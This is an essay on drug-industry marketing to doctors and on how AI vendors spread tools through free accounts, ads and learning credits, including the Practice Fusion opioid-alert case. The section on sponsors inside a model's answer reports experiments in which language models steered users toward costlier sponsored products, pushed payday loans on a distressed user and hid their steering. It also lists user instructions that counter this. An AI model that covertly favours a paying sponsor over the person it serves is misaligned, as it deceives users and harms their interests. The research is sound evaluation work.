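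More recent studies follow doctors before and after a recorded payment and find similar effects. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that each payment was associated with a 4% rise in prescriptions of the promoted drug, as Agha and Zeltzer (2019) report in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*. Agha and Zeltzer's own estimate for meals and drinks is 5%. For cancer drugs, Carey, Daly and Li found in *Nothing for Something* a 4% rise over the following year, which began sharply in the month of the payment and then faded. A doctor's fixed preferences cannot explain that timing, but a new interest in the drug might, if it led her both to accept the payment and to prescribe more.

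Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch?*, dealt with that problem by using differences in payments that the doctors had not caused. Conflict-of-interest policies at academic medical centres also affect how much drug companies pay other doctors, some more than others. In 2018 the same group estimated that payments raised prescribing of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, by 73%. Agha and Zeltzer reconcile this with their own estimate of 5% by pointing out that the larger figure measures the effect of a doctor's whole relationship with a company, while theirs measures the effect of one payment. Repeated payments, each made before the effect of the last has faded, could plausibly produce an effect as large as 73%.

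Randomised evidence is scarce and less clear. Spurling and colleagues found two randomised trials, and in both the representatives had an unusual task. In Britain, a health authority had them encourage doctors to switch to a cheaper ulcer drug. In Canada, a university trained them to promote evidence-based use of antibiotics for ear infections. Neither trial detected an effect on prescribing. The British doctors received only one visit, and the comparison group kept receiving ordinary sales calls, so the trials don't show that ordinary sales visits don't influence prescribing.

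*Effect of Exposure to Small Pharmaceutical Promotional Items on Treatment Preferences* (Grande, Frosch and colleagues, 2009) tested 352 medical students in Miami and Pennsylvania. On randomly chosen days, students signed in on a clipboard and received notepaper carrying the logo of Lipitor, a heavily promoted statin. On other days the items were plain. The students then took a computer test that measures how quickly people pair a brand with pleasant or unpleasant words, as a sign of attitudes they might not admit to. A higher score meant a stronger preference for Lipitor over Zocor, a nearly equivalent drug that was available as a cheap generic.

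Among fourth-year students in Miami, those who saw the logo scored 0.66 and the others 0.47. In Pennsylvania, where the medical school banned most company gifts, the logo had the opposite effect: those who saw it scored 0.22 and the others 0.52. The logo had no effect on third-year students at either school. It also made no difference when the researchers asked students directly which drug they preferred.

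This experiment is weak evidence that even a pen can influence a doctor, though it is often cited as proof. The Miami result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and appeared in one of four groups, and the participants did not prescribe anything. The Pennsylvania result suggests that a logo can put people off if they have learned to distrust marketing, but the two schools differ in many ways besides their rules on gifts, so those rules may not explain the different results.

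### The case that visits inform doctors

Drug companies say their representatives teach busy doctors about new treatments, and many doctors agree. In a survey of 2,608 physicians that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, 15% called the information very useful and 59% somewhat useful. Only 9% thought it very accurate, though 72% thought it somewhat accurate. A doctor can reasonably learn from a source she doesn't fully trust if she allows for its bias.

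New drugs are sometimes better, too. The anticoagulants that Agha and Zeltzer studied (Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto) prevent strokes caused by blood clots. They interact with fewer medicines than warfarin, the older standard drug, and don't require regular blood tests. A doctor who first heard about them over a sponsored lunch may have helped her patients by prescribing them, although they cost more than $500 a month and warfarin was far cheaper.

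Economists have also argued that marketing can partly correct the harm done by high prices for patented drugs. These prices discourage prescribing, so some patients who would benefit never get the drug. For example, if 100 patients would benefit but the price cuts the number treated to 60, marketing might bring it back up to 75. In the model in *No Free Lunch?*, payments moved prescribing of a class of cardiovascular drugs closer to the best level in this way.

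That argument holds only if the drug was underused, and patients and insurers still pay the high price for each of the 15 extra prescriptions. The same study found that companies aim their payments at the doctors who respond most to them. These may not be the doctors who have been undertreating their patients.

Most studies that tested whether marketing improves care found no improvement. Agha and Zeltzer compared prescriptions for patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, against clinical guidelines. Payments did not bring prescribing closer to the guidelines, either for the paid doctors or for their colleagues. Prescriptions rose both for patients who should have had the drugs and for patients who should not. Carey, Daly and Li found no improvement in cancer patients' survival, though payments also led doctors to start treating patients who were less likely to die anyway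 and so had less to gain. Warnings also seem to achieve little when the manufacturer delivers them. One study in Spurling's review detected no change in prescribing when representatives passed on warnings about the painkiller propoxyphene.

There is fairly strong evidence that visits and small gifts raise use of the promoted drug, but only weak evidence that they improve the choice between drugs. A representative can describe his company's drug truthfully to a doctor without mentioning that an older one would work as well.

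### How influence passes between colleagues

Agha and Zeltzer's main contribution was to trace the effects of marketing beyond the doctor who received it. From 2014 to 2016, the period they studied, drug companies made payments of $103 million to promote the three anticoagulants. For each drug, about a third of family doctors and cardiologists received meals or drinks. Fewer than 1% received fees for speaking or consulting, typically more than $2,000 per payment, but those fees accounted for two-thirds of the money. The fees went disproportionately to specialists with many professional contacts.

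Two doctors counted as peers if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients within a year. After one doctor received a fee, her peers increased their prescriptions of the drug by 2% on average. That is about a twentieth of the effect on the paid doctor, but she had more than 60 peers on average, so their combined effect was larger than hers. Over three years, payments of all kinds raised the American market for these drugs from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. Peers who had received none of the fees accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

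This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between doctors who did and did not accept money. A company may time a fee to coincide with a doctor's growing interest in a drug, but it does not choose when her colleagues become interested. Peer influence is still hard to isolate, because doctors who share patients might all respond at once to a local conference or to a representative working the whole area.

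A doctor can influence a colleague's prescribing without trying to persuade her. If a cardiologist starts a patient on Xarelto, the family doctor sees it in the notes, renews it, and becomes used to a drug she might not have chosen herself. This fits the finding that the effect was stronger between doctors who shared more patients, though it also persisted between doctors in different practices. In a VoxEU summary of their research, Agha and Zeltzer conclude that a hospital's own limits on payments would only partly protect its doctors from marketing.

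Colleagues seem to be better at spreading a new practice than at stopping a bad one. Agha and Zeltzer cite earlier studies in which peers helped spread new drugs, and another suggesting that peer influence may do little to curb risky or low-value prescribing. The same pattern would be worrying for high-stakes AI tools, because a doctor's enthusiasm for a tool could spread easily while her discovery that it gets paediatric doses wrong did not.

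Doctors also influence the committees that decide which drugs a hospital stocks. In a study at the University Hospitals of Cleveland that appears in both reviews, doctors who had met a company's representatives had 3.4 times the odds of asking the hospital to add that company's drugs to its formulary. Doctors who had accepted money to speak at the company's events had 3.9 times the odds. Some of them may have met the representatives because they already wanted the drug. Either way, the company gained an advocate inside the hospital, as an AI vendor hopes to do when it gives a doctor a free account.

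### A simple model of how adoption spreads

Marketing researchers often describe this mixture of outside pressure and peer influence with the Bass model:

dF/dt = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of people who have adopted a product, and 1 − *F* is the share who have not. Outside influence, such as advertising or a sales visit, is *p*, and it acts on everyone equally from the first day. Peer influence is *q*, and it acts in proportion to the number of people who have already adopted. When nobody has the product, only *p* matters, so a product with a high *q* and a tiny *p* can have almost no adopters for years.

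Starting from zero adopters, the solution is:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Setting *F* to one half and solving for *t* gives the time by which half the group has adopted:

*t* = ln(2 + *q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

| Scenario | *p* | *q* | Years until half have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
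| Little outside promotion | 0.01 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| Stronger outside promotion | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Stronger still | 0.09 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Little promotion, twice the peer influence | 0.01 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Little promotion, but 5% of people adopt on day one | 0.01 | 0.4 | 6.3 |

The first increase in promotion saves four years, but a second increase of the same size saves only 1.3, because by then most adoption comes from colleagues' influence. The last row most resembles a one-off giveaway. Persuading one professional in 20 to start immediately saves nearly three years without any further marketing, if they keep using the product and their colleagues notice.

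In the basic model everyone adopts eventually, so seeding can only bring adoption forward. Representing seeding that expands the market would require letting it change the number of eventual adopters. The model also treats everyone as equally connected, whereas doctors mostly influence the people they share patients with. It leaves out quality too, so a high *q* could mean that colleagues recommend a tool because they have tested it carefully, or that each of them assumes somebody else has.

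### Ambassadors, training courses and student accounts

AI companies also reach users through individuals. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, announced a programme for student "campus ambassadors" to run educational projects at their universities. The nearest equivalent in the drug industry is the respected physician who is paid to speak. Student ambassadors have less authority, but they reach their own classmates, who may not think of them as part of a company's marketing.

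Vendors also pay for training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The training is free to members and has the endorsement of an organisation that teachers already trust, which a visiting sales representative lacks. The union has its own reasons for wanting teachers to use AI well, so it may insist on lessons that the companies would have left out.

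Harvey's free accounts reach lawyers while they are still at law school, whereas OpenAI's clinician account reaches doctors only after they qualify. The number of participating schools or students doesn't measure how much any of these programmes increases use, since many of the students would have used AI tools anyway. Research on drug marketing suggests that each contact probably has a small effect, and that later use depends heavily on how habit-forming the product is. If 90% of a tool's users come back each month, as OpenEvidence's do, a new user stays for an average of ten months (1 / (1 − 0.9)). A student who signs up as a favour to a friend will probably stop using it sooner.

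Unlike a sales visit, training can make people more careful. A good course would show teachers or lawyers the kinds of mistakes an AI tool makes and let them practice spotting those mistakes. A vendor has some reason to pay for such a course, since users who are hurt by a tool's mistakes may stop using it. The vendor has much less reason to teach them when a rival's tool would be better or when to use no tool.

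Researchers could measure the effect of ambassadors much as Agha and Zeltzer measured the effect of speaking fees, by checking whether a new ambassador's classmates use the tool more after the appointment than students on similar courses elsewhere do. Vendors already hold the usage data. Assigning ambassadors by lottery among the universities that applied for one would give stronger evidence.

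## Prompts, rewards and advertising inside free tools

An AI vendor can renew contact with professionals through reminders built into its software, which costs less than repeatedly sending representatives, as drug companies have to do. Vendors openly describe many of these reminders in announcements and help pages.

### What the nudges reward

American doctors must keep earning continuing medical education credits, each normally representing about an hour of learning. Several vendors now give credits for using their tools. According to NYU Langone Health's *CME Credit Now Available with UpToDate Expert AI*, clinicians earn half a credit for every search in the AI version of UpToDate. AMBOSS's *CME/MOC FAQs* lists the same rate for each clinical question a user researches on its medical reference and study platform. Healio (2026), a medical news publisher, offers credits for questions that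 clinicians are "already asking in real time".

Half a credit is generous for a search that may take a minute. California requires its doctors to complete 50 hours of continuing education every two years, which 100 searches would cover. A doctor who searched as often as the average physician on OpenEvidence would reach 100 in under three months. Further credits would then be of little use to her, so the reward probably affects which tool she gets used to more than how many questions she asks in the long run.

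Doximity, an online network for doctors, gives users half a continuing medical education credit for reading an answer that reviewers have checked for accuracy, according to its *CME FAQ details*. The user also fills in a short questionnaire and ticks a box stating that the content is free of commercial bias. Doximity requires that tick before it issues the credit, although someone who has read one answer can hardly know whether the statement is true.

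On OpenEvidence's free education platform, a clinician takes something she looked up, considers how it applies to her practice and writes down what she learned. OpenEvidence presents this as "a natural and meaningful extension of clinical practice". Writing a reflection may well help her remember the answer, including a wrong answer if she didn't go back to the sources.

Other nudges make the tool easier to use. ChatGPT for Clinicians comes with starter prompts for common tasks, so new users don't have to decide what to ask. OpenAI's examples include drafting a referral letter and reasoning through possible diagnoses. The prompts make both equally easy to start, though an unchecked mistake in the diagnostic reasoning could do far more harm. OpenEvidence invites users to sign up for a weekly email about new findings, which can bring back a doctor who had no question in mind. At Mount Sinai,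 a link in the patient's record opens OpenEvidence directly, so doctors are most likely to use it while deciding what to do for that patient.

Nextvisit AI, which makes an AI scribe, pays users up to $100 for each colleague who signs up through the user's personal link and becomes an active user. It shows the referrer a list of the colleagues who have signed up, with the status of each, such as "Pending Subscription". The referrer therefore has a reason to encourage hesitant colleagues and can see who they are. The payment is much smaller than the $2,000 or more that drug companies typically pay a doctor to speak, but any American user can earn it. The published rules require referrals to comply with health care regulations but do not require the referrer to tell the colleague about the payment.

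These nudges reward searching, reading, reflecting and recruiting, but none rewards a doctor for opening a cited paper and finding that it doesn't support the answer. A vendor could easily offer credits for that, and it would be a better lesson than an ordinary search.

### How far prompts move doctors

Hospitals have tested prompts in medical software for decades. A 2020 meta-analysis in the BMJ by Kwan and colleagues pooled 108 controlled trials of on-screen decision support. On average, the prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by about 6 percentage points. The gain was at least 10 points in the most successful quarter of the trials, and 62 points in one trial.

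Defaults can have a much larger effect. Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that the University of Pennsylvania's health system had changed its prescribing software so that prescriptions went out as generics unless the doctor opted out by ticking a box. Generic prescribing rose from about 75% to 98%. There was no control group, but it is hard to think of another cause for so large a jump at that time. A default works even when doctors pay no attention to it, whereas an alert needs their attention and often doesn't get it. Zimmerman, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cites a study in which clinicians ignored between 49% and 96% of safety notifications.

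Comparing doctors with their peers can also change what they prescribe. A trial in 47 primary care practices, published by Meeker and colleagues in JAMA in 2016, tested three ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for infections that antibiotics don't help. Some doctors received a monthly email telling them whether they were among the "top performers". Their rate of unnecessary prescribing fell from 19.9% to 3.7%, but the rate in the control practices also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the emails accounted for only about 5 percentage points of the drop. Doctors who had to type a justification into the patient's record cut their rate by about 7 points more than the control group. A pop-up that suggested alternatives had no clear effect.

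All of these prompts aimed to improve care, and most doctors presumably agreed with that aim. Doctors might resist a prompt they recognised as commercial, but there is no obvious reason why one they did not recognise would work less well than these did. The trials measured clinical decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a learning credit or a starter prompt raises use of an AI tool. Vendors could test this by giving the credits to a random half of their new users, and some may already have done so privately.

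### Advertising and the free account

OpenEvidence pays for free access partly by selling advertisements, many of them to drug companies. Doctors see the ads during the roughly five-second wait for an answer. The company told The New York Times that it shows physicians ads on 5% of their questions. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion in July 2025 and $12 billion six months later.

A rate of 5% is low. Physicians ask an average of 37 questions in each month that they use the tool, so a typical user would see about two ads a month. Doctors in Mizik and Jacobson's study received about that many sales visits for every single drug, and each visit lasted minutes. But the ads could still be heavily targeted. If the company showed them only on treatment questions, which make up about a third of what physicians ask, a doctor would see an ad on about 15% of her treatment questions. Doctors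 asked 30 million questions in May 2026, so a 5% rate would mean about 1.5 million ads that month.

The timing may matter more than the number. A representative who visits on Tuesday hopes that the doctor will remember his drug on Thursday, but an ad in OpenEvidence can appear while she is deciding how to treat a patient. In a June 2026 JAMA article, Nina Singh, a physician, and Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, warned that such ads can influence clinicians, especially when exposure is high and the ads appear next to relevant clinical questions. A summary that Silva shared sets out the four safeguards they propose:

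- A clear separation between ads and clinical answers.
- Transparent labelling of ads.
- Strict limits on targeting ads by what the doctor has just asked.
- Continuing oversight by health systems and professional organisations.

OpenEvidence already promises the first two. In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) says that its answers and ads come from "fully unconnected systems", that it marks ads clearly, and that advertisers cannot influence an answer. It also argues that advertising lets it serve doctors in small practices on the same terms as those in rich institutions. Singh and Mello accept that advertising widens access for clinicians whose employers don't subscribe to a paid service.

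The two sides disagree most about the third safeguard. OpenEvidence's policy includes "contextual advertising" among the formats it may accept, which usually means matching an ad to what the user is reading. This would not break the promise about answers, because a question can determine the ad without the ad affecting the answer. A cancer specialist might see a five-second ad for one of three drugs and then get an unbiased comparison of all three. Advertisers probably pay most for this kind of placement, so a strict limit would reduce the income that keeps the tool free. Weighing the limit against access would require knowing how much income would be lost, and the company has not published that figure.

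OpenEvidence's advertising policy also leaves advertisers responsible for the accuracy of their ads and lets the company change the policy at any time. Neither term is unusual for a website, but a hospital that bought a reference service could negotiate both, while an individual doctor with a free account cannot.

EBSCO, which sells a rival reference tool by subscription, objects to drug ads in tools that also award learning credits. It notes that medical journals' own standards forbid selling an ad to run beside an article on the same product. EBSCO gains if doctors leave free tools, but the comparison is fair because journals also depend on drug advertising, and their editors still rejected that placement.

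Advertising may also affect patients. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the risk that ads in chatbots will influence which doctors, tests and treatments patients choose. A patient who asks for an advertised drug puts pressure on the doctor, even if the doctor's own tool carries no ads.

### The Practice Fusion case

A sponsor has already paid to shape the advice inside a free medical tool. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors a free electronic health record system, which tens of thousands of clinicians used. Drug companies paid it to show alerts on the doctor's screen during consultations. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) describes one of these deals in detail, and Practice Fusion accepted the account as true in an agreement with prosecutors. The client, which the document does not name,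 was Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin.

Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered using the software to check whether patients had a history of substance abuse before they started long-term opioid treatment, but dropped the idea. By March 2015 a Practice Fusion salesman was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was declining, and that doctors were hesitant to use high doses, mostly because of "political pressure". Practice Fusion pitched an alert that would help reverse the decline.

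Purdue's main products were extended-release opioids, which work over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. Practice Fusion's presentation listed patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids as targets. An employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue, or about $3,000 to $4,100 per patient.

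Practice Fusion's staff knew that selling medical alerts on the basis of expected sales was illegal. One employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Another wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study", and the proposal did include one, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After a meeting with Purdue's product managers in September 2015, a colleague reported that they had no interest in the study and that "this was all about marketing".

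The $959,700 contract took effect in March 2016. In it, the companies agreed that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Meanwhile, Purdue's director of electronic marketing was suggesting changes to the alert. One of them led to extended-release opioids appearing among the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

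That same month the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published new guidance on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did use opioids, to start with immediate-release drugs at the lowest effective dose. People working on the alert at both companies read the guidance but left out its recommendations. They took most of their list of treatments from a medical journal article that warned it was not meant as clinical instruction, then added opioids and left out the article's advice on screening patients for addiction. Mann (2020) reported for NPR that, according to a federal prosecutor, Purdue had rejected a plan to put addiction warnings in the pop-ups.

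The alert went live in July 2016. Its first message encouraged the clinician to record a pain score. If a patient reported pain of at least four out of ten twice within three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second message suggested a longer pain questionnaire. A third prompted the clinician to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options. One option was opioids, including extended-release opioids, presented as equal to physical therapy or paracetamol. The menu offered opioids even for patients whose pain was not severe and who had never taken one.

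By the end of November the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. In December Practice Fusion reported to Purdue that prescribing was shifting toward extended-release opioids. It also reported that patients on those drugs were the least likely of any group to have less pain, though their pain may have been the hardest to treat to begin with. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting had doubts and considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The papers Practice Fusion supplied for the legal review did not explain the programme's commercial purpose. The alert ran until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

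It is uncertain how many prescriptions the alert caused. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but they were seeing patients in pain and would have prescribed more opioids anyway. Practice Fusion's report of a shift in prescribing had the same weakness as any before-and-after comparison. The company also had a motive to report a shift, because it had sold the programme on its results.

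An alert that doctors mostly ignore can still be worth buying. According to the sales forecast, Practice Fusion needed to win 2,777 patients to bring Purdue at least $8.5 million. That is about one in every 2,700 patients whose visits set off the alert in its first five months. Nobody would notice so small a change in their own prescribing or a colleague's. Doctors who say that pop-ups don't influence them could be right about almost every pop-up they have seen, and the sponsor would still earn back many times what it spent.

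In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The total included a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million that Purdue had paid, and $118.6 million in civil settlements. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlements covered the opioid allegations, allegations about alerts for other drug companies under 13 further deals, and a separate claim that Practice Fusion had misled the body that certified its software. Practice Fusion admitted the criminal conduct in the opioid case but did not admit the other allegations, and no court ruled on them. The agreement required an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alert.

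Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to charges that included conspiring with Practice Fusion to violate anti-kickback law. Purdue's chairman admitted that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had not given its independent overseer enough access to information or replaced the overseer after it resigned. The company denied this but paid $200,000 in 2022 to settle the dispute, according to the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

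### Sponsors inside a language model's answer

Practice Fusion's staff had to write an alert and decide when it would appear. With a chatbot, a vendor could favour a sponsor by adding one sentence to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models behave when the operator's interests conflict with the user's. Most of the models put the company first in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it was almost twice as expensive as the alternative, and GPT 5.1 interrupted the user's purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time.

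Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues had also tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the main experiment, the model acted as an assistant on a travel site that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials.

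Maier and colleagues then added a short instruction to the user's message and counted how often the models still recommended the expensive flight.

| What the user adds | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
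| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A second language model judged which flight each reply recommended. At baseline, the share of sponsored recommendations from the open models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model did the grading. The results with the added instructions varied much less, so the remedy clearly works for flights, although the size of the original problem is uncertain.

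The most effective instruction would be harder to use in medicine. It asks for a table and tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which in this experiment was always the one without a sponsor. A doctor choosing a blood thinner has to consider bleeding risk, kidney function and other drugs as well as price. She could still ask for a neutral table of every option, but no simple rule would then pick the right one. She would also have to suspect a problem before thinking to ask.

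Another limit is that Maier and colleagues tested the instruction only on flights. In a separate experiment, the system prompt told the models to promote three payday lenders, which make small short-term loans at very high interest, to a user who described being in financial trouble. The open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A keyword search counted any mention of a lender as promotion, but a manual check of 30 replies put the resulting overcount at less than 2%. Maier and colleagues doubt that a neutral comparison would help someone in distress who is in no position to shop around, and they conclude that only safety training would prevent such promotion. The two OpenAI models they tested are several generations old, so newer ones may behave better.

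The size of the sponsor's payment had little effect on recommendations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by about 80 points. If models treated drugs the same way, they would recommend expensive brands more often to well-insured patients than to patients who pay out of pocket.

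These experiments measured what a model recommends, but a person can refuse a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what people choose. Its 2,012 participants picked an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with search, which gave those books better placement, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted them.

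Labelling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of participants detected the steering. The effect on prescribing would probably be smaller, because doctors know much more about drugs than most readers know about unfamiliar e-books, and they have more reason to be careful. But a sponsor would recoup its spending from a shift of far less than 40 points, as Purdue's forecast showed.

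### When the ads stay outside the model

These experiments show what a vendor could do, but they are not evidence that OpenEvidence does it. The company states that advertisers have no influence on its answers. If that is true, the closest comparison in the e-book experiment is the search engine, where better placement barely changed what people chose. An ad shown during a five-second wait would then be a much smaller concern than a sponsored answer.

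Research on drug marketing is a reason not to dismiss such ads altogether, because small effects add up when a company repeats its contacts. An ad that appears beside a relevant question twice a month may be more like those repeated contacts than like a single choice of an e-book.

Outsiders can't confirm the separation from a policy page. Practice Fusion's contract also included a promise to follow the guidelines and favour no product, while its staff were designing an alert to sell one. Researchers could test an AI tool without seeing its system prompt by asking it the same few hundred treatment questions every month, comparing the answers with current guidelines, and checking whether a drug appears more often once its maker starts advertising on the tool. They would have to allow for new evidence about the drug, since companies often advertise most just after a trial succeeds. Singh and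 Mello's fourth safeguard, continuing oversight, would need something like this to go beyond reading the vendor's promises.

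## Adoption that bypasses the institution

A hospital can oversee an AI tool only if it knows its staff are using it. When a vendor gives the tool directly to doctors, the hospital may not find out until thousands of them use it out of habit, and it may have to get usage figures from the vendor. The hospital must then ban the tool, adopt it officially or ignore its use.

### What a lone sign-up leaves out

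Cedars-Sinai, like UCI Health, has a committee that reviews every AI system before it goes live. According to Cedars-Sinai (2026), the committee also audits each system's effects later and checks the system against the hospital's rules on patient privacy, intellectual property and human verification of AI output. The table compares what an institution can do with what usually happens when a professional opens a free account alone.

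| Step | Adoption by an institution | One professional signing up alone |
|---|---|---|
| Security | IT staff examine how the software stores data and connects to other systems | The professional relies on the vendor's description |
| Privacy | Lawyers negotiate what the vendor may do with the data | The professional accepts the vendor's standard terms |
| Quality | Evaluators compare products or run a pilot | The professional forms her own impression |
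| Legal authority | Specialists check that the organisation may use the tool and that the vendor obtained its data lawfully | Usually nobody checks |
| Training | The employer can require it | The vendor may offer it |
| Monitoring | The employer can track use, audit results and switch the tool off | Only the vendor has the full records |

Some of these checks remain in a weaker form. The Miami Herald reports that OpenEvidence tells doctors not to enter information that identifies a patient. OpenAI lets clinicians sign a privacy agreement themselves. A doctor can also judge fairly well whether a tool saves her time.

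Monitoring is much harder for one person to replace. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains the same dangerous mistake about doses for children with kidney disease. A physician who asks 37 questions a month, the average on OpenEvidence, would see it about once in 27 months and would probably take it for a fluke. Together, 3,000 such physicians would see it about 111 times a month. Even if they noticed and reported only one case in ten, a hospital collecting the reports would receive about 11 in the first month.

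### From doctors' phones to the patient record

Daniel Nadler, the founder of OpenEvidence, said, "We treated physicians like consumers." A company that does this doesn't need approval from a hospital's technology department.

Nicholas Gavin, an emergency physician at Mount Sinai in New York, saw the result on an overnight shift in the summer of 2025, when two medical students and a trainee doctor consulted OpenEvidence within seconds of a patient arriving with puzzling symptoms. Gavin is also the hospital system's chief clinical innovation officer, so he would normally help bring in such a tool. The system's executives learned that a third of their 9,000 doctors were regular users only when they met with OpenEvidence's leaders, presumably because only the company had the usage records.

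On 31 March 2026 Mount Sinai (2026) announced that staff could open OpenEvidence from inside the patient record. The agreement covered nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. Mount Sinai has more than 9,000 doctors and 8,600 nurses, nearly six times the 3,000 doctors who already used the tool regularly.

The link did not give OpenEvidence any patient data. Gavin said that sharing data might come later, but only after rigorous testing. Mount Sinai skipped the usual pilot for the link. Gavin told Fierce Healthcare that the hospital runs pilots when it needs them but that "this was not one of those situations", though it would keep evaluating the tool. Sutter Health, a hospital system in California, and Cedars-Sinai also gave the tool to everyone at once. Shaun Miller, the chief health informatics officer at Cedars-Sinai, said this would make access fair, speed up adoption and bring in early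 feedback from many specialties.

Thousands of doctors at Mount Sinai had tried OpenEvidence unofficially and wanted to keep it, but their use did not test the tool as a pilot could have. McLeod Health's pilot of AI scribes at least measured how long doctors spent on notes, whereas nobody at Mount Sinai had set out to count OpenEvidence's mistakes during this period. Doctors who were disappointed with the tool may also have stopped using it, and so would not have been among those asking for it.

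Other hospitals went further. In May, Cedars-Sinai let OpenEvidence draw on a patient's previous procedures, medications and allergies, on condition that the company not store the information or use it for anything except that patient's care. The University of Texas Medical Branch put the tool inside its record system in March, and UTMB (2026) has since reported strong growth in users and questions. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because use of OpenEvidence was rising across the country.

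The free integration that OpenEvidence announced on 3 December is open to every health system and medical practice in the United States. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that the integration works with any certified record system and includes help with the launch. The company already had partnerships with more than 500 health systems and provider groups.

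### How existing use changes the bargain

When doctors already use a product, their hospital is in a weaker position, mainly because refusing the product has different consequences. A hospital that turns down a product its doctors don't use leaves them with the tools they had before. But by the time Mount Sinai considered OpenEvidence, refusing would have meant taking it away from 3,000 doctors or leaving them to use it on their own phones.

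A committee might score a tool at −1, meaning slightly worse than having no such tool, and reject it if a salesperson brought it in. But if doctors were already using the tool without a privacy agreement or any monitoring, the committee might score that situation at −3. Approving the tool would then be a two-point improvement, so the committee would approve a tool it would otherwise have rejected, without lowering its standards.

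A ban that everyone obeyed would score 0 and beat both. The argument for approval therefore holds only if the hospital can't enforce a ban, or can't do so at a reasonable cost. Hospital managers could easily persuade themselves of this, since a ban would also be unpopular. Gavin recalls that a senior physician, whose opinion of the project he didn't know, answered "Yesterday" when he asked when the hospital should get it done.

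The people reviewing a tool may also be using it. If a third of a hospital's doctors are regular users and six doctors join the committee at random, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them is a user (1 − (2/3)⁶). A user's experience with the product is useful to the committee, but that doctor may find it hard to be neutral about a tool she relies on. Rival vendors must show that their product is better and also persuade doctors to give up a familiar one.

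Existing use also helps hospitals, because they know that doctors want the product and are less likely to launch software that nobody opens. Hospitals also control things an individual doctor can't give a vendor, such as patient records and a place on every clinician's screen. Mount Sinai used that control to withhold patient data, and Cedars-Sinai used it to set conditions on how OpenEvidence could handle data.

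A zero price reduces this leverage, since a customer who pays nothing cannot threaten to stop paying. In May 2026 Mount Sinai, Sutter Health and Cedars-Sinai were using the version of OpenEvidence with ads. Miller compared the ads to those in medical journals. Nadler said the company was developing an ad-free version for large systems that wanted one. A hospital that accepts the December offer should find out which version it is getting, and what the company will do if the hospital later wants the ads removed.

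### Clearview AI's free trials for police

Clearview AI bypassed police chiefs in much the same way, and there is more evidence of the results. Its software compares a photograph of a face with billions of images the company has copied from websites and social media. Most of its free trials gave officers unlimited searches for 30 days. An email to police in Lakeland, Florida, promised "No strings attached" and a one-minute installation. The company encouraged officers to test the software on friends and relatives.

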